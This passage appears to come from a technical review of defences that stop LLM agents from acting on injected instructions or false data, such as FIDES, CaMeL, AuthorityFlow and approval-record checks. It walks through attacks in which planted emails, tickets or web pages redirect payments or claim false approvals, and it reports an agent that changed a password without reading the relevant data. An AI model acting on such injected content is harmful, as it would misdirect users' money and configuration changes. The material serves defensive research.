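Yu and colleagues knew of no comprehensive benchmark for this kind of attack. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*, have since built one on AgentDojo's four settings. It has 144 cases, each run with and without the attacker's text. The attacker can write anything outsiders normally can, such as emails, reviews and transaction notes, but can't alter protected records. An attack succeeds if the attacker's value appears in a tool call that the agent executes.

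Without a defence, attacks succeeded in 134 of the 144 cases (93.06%) against Qwen3.6-27B and in 57.64% against the older GPT-4o.

Results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggest that a model can learn to ignore injected instructions and still accept false data. Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, tried both attacks on the same AgentDojo tasks. Against Claude, injected instructions succeeded in 12.37% of tasks and malicious data in 38.14%. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern, with 73.20% and 45.36%. Both models are old.

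### Labels and rules in FIDES

Information-flow control labels each piece of data and keeps the labels attached as programs copy and combine the data. Rules then determine which actions may use data with a given label. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applied this to agents in a Microsoft system called FIDES.

FIDES uses two kinds of label. An integrity label is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). When software combines two pieces of data, the result is trusted only if both were:

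T ⊔ T = T, T ⊔ U = U, U ⊔ U = U

A confidentiality label lists the people who may read a piece of data, and data combined from two sources may go only to people on both lists. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of the two.

Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a context influenced a model's output, so FIDES gives the output the combined label of everything in the context. One untrusted web page would then make every later tool call untrusted. To avoid this, FIDES keeps trusted fields visible to the acting model but stores untrusted results in variables the model can't read, as in Willison's two-model design.

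Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels against the rules. Costa and colleagues describe two basic rules. The agent may take an action with real consequences only if the call and its arguments are trusted, and it may send data out only through a channel whose readers are all allowed to see that data.

The payment to Doctor John would run as follows:

1. The user's request is trusted. The acting model calls a lookup tool.
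2. The tool returns a web page labelled U. FIDES stores the page in a variable, so the acting model's context remains trusted.
3. A quarantined model extracts the email address from the page. The address gets the label T ⊔ U = U and goes into another variable.
4. The acting model calls the payment tool with the amount from the user's request (T) and the stored address (U).
5. The rule requires trusted arguments, so the software refuses the payment and reports the violation to the acting model.

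The agent can then look up the address in a trusted source, such as a contact list that only the user can edit, or ask the user. The rule would have blocked the payment even if the page had given the right address, because it checks only where the address came from.

A developer can set a different rule for each argument. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, the recipient of a message must be trusted, but the message may contain text from the web. This suits many tasks, since people often want to send summaries of things that strangers wrote.

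However, the tested version of FIDES used a looser rule for payments, which checked the label of the tool call but not the labels of its arguments. Step 5 would have succeeded under that rule, because the acting model chose the call in a trusted context. FIDES can stop the false address under the stricter rule, but its published results don't measure how well it does so.

Those results are very good against AgentDojo's usual injected instructions. With GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on an undefended agent, 21 on FIDES without rules and none on FIDES with rules. (AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three successes with rules, but Costa and colleagues inspected these and rejected them.) The benchmark has no labels, so they marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. The labels therefore matched the attacks exactly, but a developer facing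 unknown attackers won't have that advantage.

The table shows the share of tasks that agents using OpenAI's o1 model completed when nobody was attacking.

| Setting | No defence | Labels and rules, nothing hidden | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 70.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 82.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 96.2% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 87.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |

Hiding untrusted data in variables recovered much of the utility lost to the rules, except in travel. Utility was still badly reduced in banking, though Costa and colleagues say most of these failures are intended. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. A bill is outside text that specifies where to send money, so a rule strict enough to stop the attack will also stop the agent from paying the bill.

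Trusted inputs don't guarantee a sensible decision either. In one task, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the transactions' untrusted descriptions, leaving only amounts and dates. The agent judged a large payment to be suspicious and changed the password without reading the description. This broke no rule, and the benchmark counted the task as complete.

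### Fixed plans and policies in CaMeL

CaMeL (Debenedetti, Shumailov et al., 2025) fixes more of the agent's plan in advance than FIDES does. Before seeing any outside data, its privileged model writes a Python program that makes all the necessary calls to tools and to the quarantined model. A special interpreter runs the program, records which sources each value depends on, and checks every tool call against the developer's policies before running it.

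A fixed program keeps injected text from adding a tool call, but the text can still redirect the payment by supplying a false address. The program would look up the doctor, extract an address and pay it, even if the address were false. Only a policy can stop that, such as one requiring the recipient to come from the user or a protected contact list.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured how much the fixed program reduces task success with recent models. They tested systems in which one agent delegates work to others and every agent runs CaMeL. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. They set no policies, so their attack results don't cover false values.

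Most of the lost tasks failed because the privileged model had to commit to a program before seeing any data. Some failed because of false values that no attacker had supplied. When an agent couldn't find data for the exact machine or dates requested, it sometimes returned data for a similar machine or a nearby period, and the requesting program continued without detecting the substitution.

In a version of AgentDojo adapted to several agents, CaMeL reduced average attack success from 12.9% to 0.2%. In every attack that still worked, one agent copied text from a tool result into its instructions to another agent, which then treated the text as a trusted request. Peters-Gill and colleagues changed the interpreter so that such text has to travel separately from the instructions, and attack success fell to zero. Attack success against GPT-5.5 was zero even without CaMeL. They take this as a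 limit of the benchmark's attacks, not as proof that the model is immune.

By design, CaMeL also lets untrusted data have some influence on what the program does. Suppose the program pays an invoice if its status is "due" and otherwise does nothing. Whoever controls the status decides whether the invoice is paid, but can't add a third option. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge a flaw that *The LLMbda Calculus* identified in the interpreter, which can leave a value labelled as trusted even when an untrusted condition determined it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that CaMeL's restricted version of Python still has features that prevent strong guarantees about information flow, and recommends a purpose-built language with simpler rules.

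Wang and colleagues tested CaMeL with policies turned on, so their results do cover false values.

| Defence | Attack success, Qwen3.6-27B | Attack success, GPT-4o | Utility without attack, Qwen3.6-27B | Utility without attack, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.06% | 57.64% | 90.28% | 81.94% |
| Spotlighting | 69.44% | 59.72% | 92.36% | 84.72% |
| DRIFT | 39.58% | 37.50% | 86.11% | 79.86% |
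| CaMeL with policies | 0.69% | 2.08% | 43.75% | 39.58% |
| AuthorityFlow | 9.03% | 5.56% | 82.64% | 73.61% |

Spotlighting marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it from instructions, which helps little when that text contains no instructions. CaMeL let through only one attack in 144 with Qwen and three with GPT-4o, but the agent completed fewer than half of the tasks. Some of the loss in task completion may be due to the models, since the strongest models in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests lost less.

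AuthorityFlow, Wang and colleagues' own defence, aims to keep more of the utility by deciding which facts each part of a tool result may determine. It derives these permissions from the user's request and the tool descriptions, and fixes them before it examines the agent's proposed call. A hotel review, for instance, might be allowed to inform the choice of hotel but not to supply its location. The system then traces each important argument in the call to the text that supports it, and blocks the call if that text was not permitted to determine that fact. AuthorityFlow relies on a second language model, so it can make mistakes that a plain comparison of labels would not, which may be why more attacks got through than with CaMeL.

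*ToolFence* (2026) uses the user's authenticated request to fix which tools the agent may call and which sources sensitive arguments may come from. Deterministic code then rechecks the values on every outgoing call. *PACE* (2026) also places the decision to allow an action at the last tool call before an outside effect, and warns that repairs can undo a check. Software that restores a blocked call or rewrites an approved one may execute something that no rule has examined, so it should check the final version again.

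### Asking the user

Kim and colleagues' system, Prompt Flow Integrity, leaves the decision to the user. As in Willison's design, the agent that acts receives only labels such as "#DATA0" in place of untrusted data. If it tries to use a label in a sensitive tool call or in its final answer, the system shows the user the underlying data, its source and its intended use. The user can allow the use once, always or never.

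No attack of either kind succeeded in Kim and colleagues' tests of this system. They counted an attack as stopped whenever the user got an alert, because the user might refuse. But a user who doesn't know Doctor John's address may not recognise a false one, although seeing that it came from an unfamiliar website would help.

They also report no false alarms, but they count an alert as correct whenever untrusted data reaches a sensitive operation, so an alert about the doctor's real address would count as correct. On AgentDojo, users would get about 1.5 alerts per task, compared with 4.1 if the agent asked before every tool call. Even so, alerts may still be frequent enough for people to approve them without reading. Average response time rose from 5.5 to 8.9 seconds, and it more than tripled on tasks that used a command line. The number of tokens nearly doubled.

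### Checking actions against trusted records

A different kind of check compares the agent's proposed action with a record that the attacker can't edit. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib et al., 2026) tested this for agents that help run computer networks. These agents can change the configuration of live equipment, and they read trouble tickets, alerts, logs and chat messages, many of which contain text from outsiders.

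The benchmark has 130 invented scenarios. In 40 of them, the agent gets an ordinary fault to investigate. Another 40 contain blunt malicious instructions, such as to skip the approval process. Another 40 contain more plausible falsehoods, such as that a manager has already approved a change or that a supplier's emergency notice requires one. In the last ten, someone really has approved a change and the agent should make it. The agent proposes a single call to one of six simulated tools. These tools read measurements, logs, manuals and the network's layout, open tickets, and change configurations.

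Three small models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-7B) each ran the 80 attack scenarios, for a total of 240 runs per defence. An action counted as unsafe if, for example, it changed a configuration without a verified approval. It counted as useful if it helped with the operator's task.

| Defence | Unsafe actions under attack | Useful actions under attack | Useful actions on approved changes |
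|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.50% | 16.67% | 100% |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 25.63% | 72.69% | 100% |
| The same, repeated after the outside text | 21.67% | 75.00% | Not tested |
| Marks around the outside text | 18.33% | 77.50% | Not tested |
| Second call to the model, as a judge | 10.00% | 84.58% | Not tested |
| Ban on configuration changes | 5.00% | 94.17% | 0% |
| Check against the approval record | 0.00% | 99.17% | 100% |

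Without a defence, false claims of authority led to unsafe actions 97.5% of the time, compared with 67.5% for blunt commands. They were also harder to stop with every prompt-based defence.

Ordinary code checks the proposed action against the approval record. It allows a configuration change only if the record shows a current approval, an open maintenance window, a change request number, and the same tool, device and configuration that the agent has proposed. If anything differs, the software takes a harmless action instead, usually fetching logs. Text in a ticket saying that a manager approved the change doesn't affect this check, because the code never reads the ticket.

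The ban on configuration changes seems almost as safe, but it also blocked every approved change. It missed 12 requests for the network's internal layout, which an attacker could use to plan further attacks. The judge did better than the prompts, but it couldn't verify approvals because it had no access to the approval records.

The zero follows largely from the setup, since the attacker couldn't alter the records and none of the attack scenarios had a matching approval. Shayoni and colleagues separately tested the code with 90 approvals, each altered to contain at least one wrong detail, and it blocked them all. They state that a compromised or outdated record could lead to a wrong decision. They tested only single actions, not attacks in which one tool's result influences a later call. The models are small and old, so the rates without the check are a poor guide to current agents, but the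 check doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

They conclude that high-impact actions need authorisation at execution, based on records kept separate from the text the model reads, and that prompt-based defences should supplement this check.

The same approach would work for Doctor John if the user's bank keeps a list of approved payees. The software would compare the proposed address with the doctor's entry and block the payment if they differ. Unlike a label rule, this comparison lets a correct address through even if the agent found it on an untrusted page. It can't help the first time a user pays someone, because there is no entry to compare with.

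### Whether input validation is still needed

What the model reads may seem unimportant if software checks every consequential action. Shayoni and colleagues' results lend this some support, because their check left no unsafe actions for stricter validation of the tickets to prevent.

Yet the layers stop different harms:

| Harm | Schema check on incoming data | Rule on an argument's origin | Comparison with a trusted record |
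|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed data takes over a conventional program | Often | No | No |
| Injected text leads to an unapproved payment | Only if no free text gets through | Yes | Yes |
| A payment goes to a false but valid address | No | Yes, if the rule covers the recipient | Yes, if the payee has an entry |
| The trusted source is itself wrong | No | No | No |
| The agent gives a false answer and takes no action | Only if the value is impossible | No, though a label can warn the user | No |

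A check on the agent's tool calls runs too late to protect the software that fetches and decodes the data. In the eduroam attack, text from a DNS record became configuration as soon as a script wrote it to a file. If an agent's lookup tool had the same fault, it would do the damage before the model produced any output.

Action checks also cover only the actions their designers recognised as dangerous. The ban on configuration changes missed the requests for the network's layout because nobody had listed that tool. A call can also look routine when its effect is hidden. In Hall and Engelbrecht's demonstration, the agent started a setup script, which then fetched its command from DNS.

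Blocking an action doesn't complete the user's task, so an attacker who only wants to stop a payment can plant a false address and let the defence block the payment. With AuthorityFlow and Qwen3.6-27B, attacks succeeded in only 9.03% of Wang and colleagues' cases, but the agent completed the user's task in 27.08% of them. When the researchers added a step that proposed a corrected value and checked it again, the agent completed 58.33%. NetInjectBench makes the problem of unfinished tasks look smaller because it counts fetching the logs as useful.

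Schemas can make the rules on actions less restrictive. Costa and colleagues extend their labels to include a value's type, so a policy can treat a yes or no from an untrusted email differently from a paragraph of text. Under such a policy, an agent could check whether an email requests a meeting and then create a calendar event, because the email contributed only one bit to that choice. If the email reached the agent as free text, the same policy would have to block the event.

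The outgoing calls also need validation and normalisation. In NetInjectBench, 76.92% of the undefended models' outputs used nonstandard names for arguments or devices, or nonstandard time formats, and software had to correct them before scoring. Without this correction, a comparison with an approval record would reject many legitimate calls. The correction has to be conservative, because if it gave two different devices the same name, an approval for one would also cover the other.

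None of these checks does much to stop the agent from giving a false answer. FIDES treats replies to the user as harmless by default. When Costa and colleagues counted real injections, they excluded an AgentDojo attack that only makes the agent praise a particular hotel. They also note that a malicious email could make the agent produce an empty summary. A stricter policy could limit answers to trusted text, but then the agent could hardly summarise email or search the web. Shayoni and colleagues didn't measure misleading explanations.

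Kim and colleagues raise an alert when outside data reaches the final answer, but outside data reaches it whenever a user asks what a web page says. The alert shows where the answer came from but doesn't show whether it is right. If the agent only reports Doctor John's address and the user makes the payment by hand, there is no agent action to block. The user then has to check the address against another source, such as an old invoice or a phone call to the clinic.
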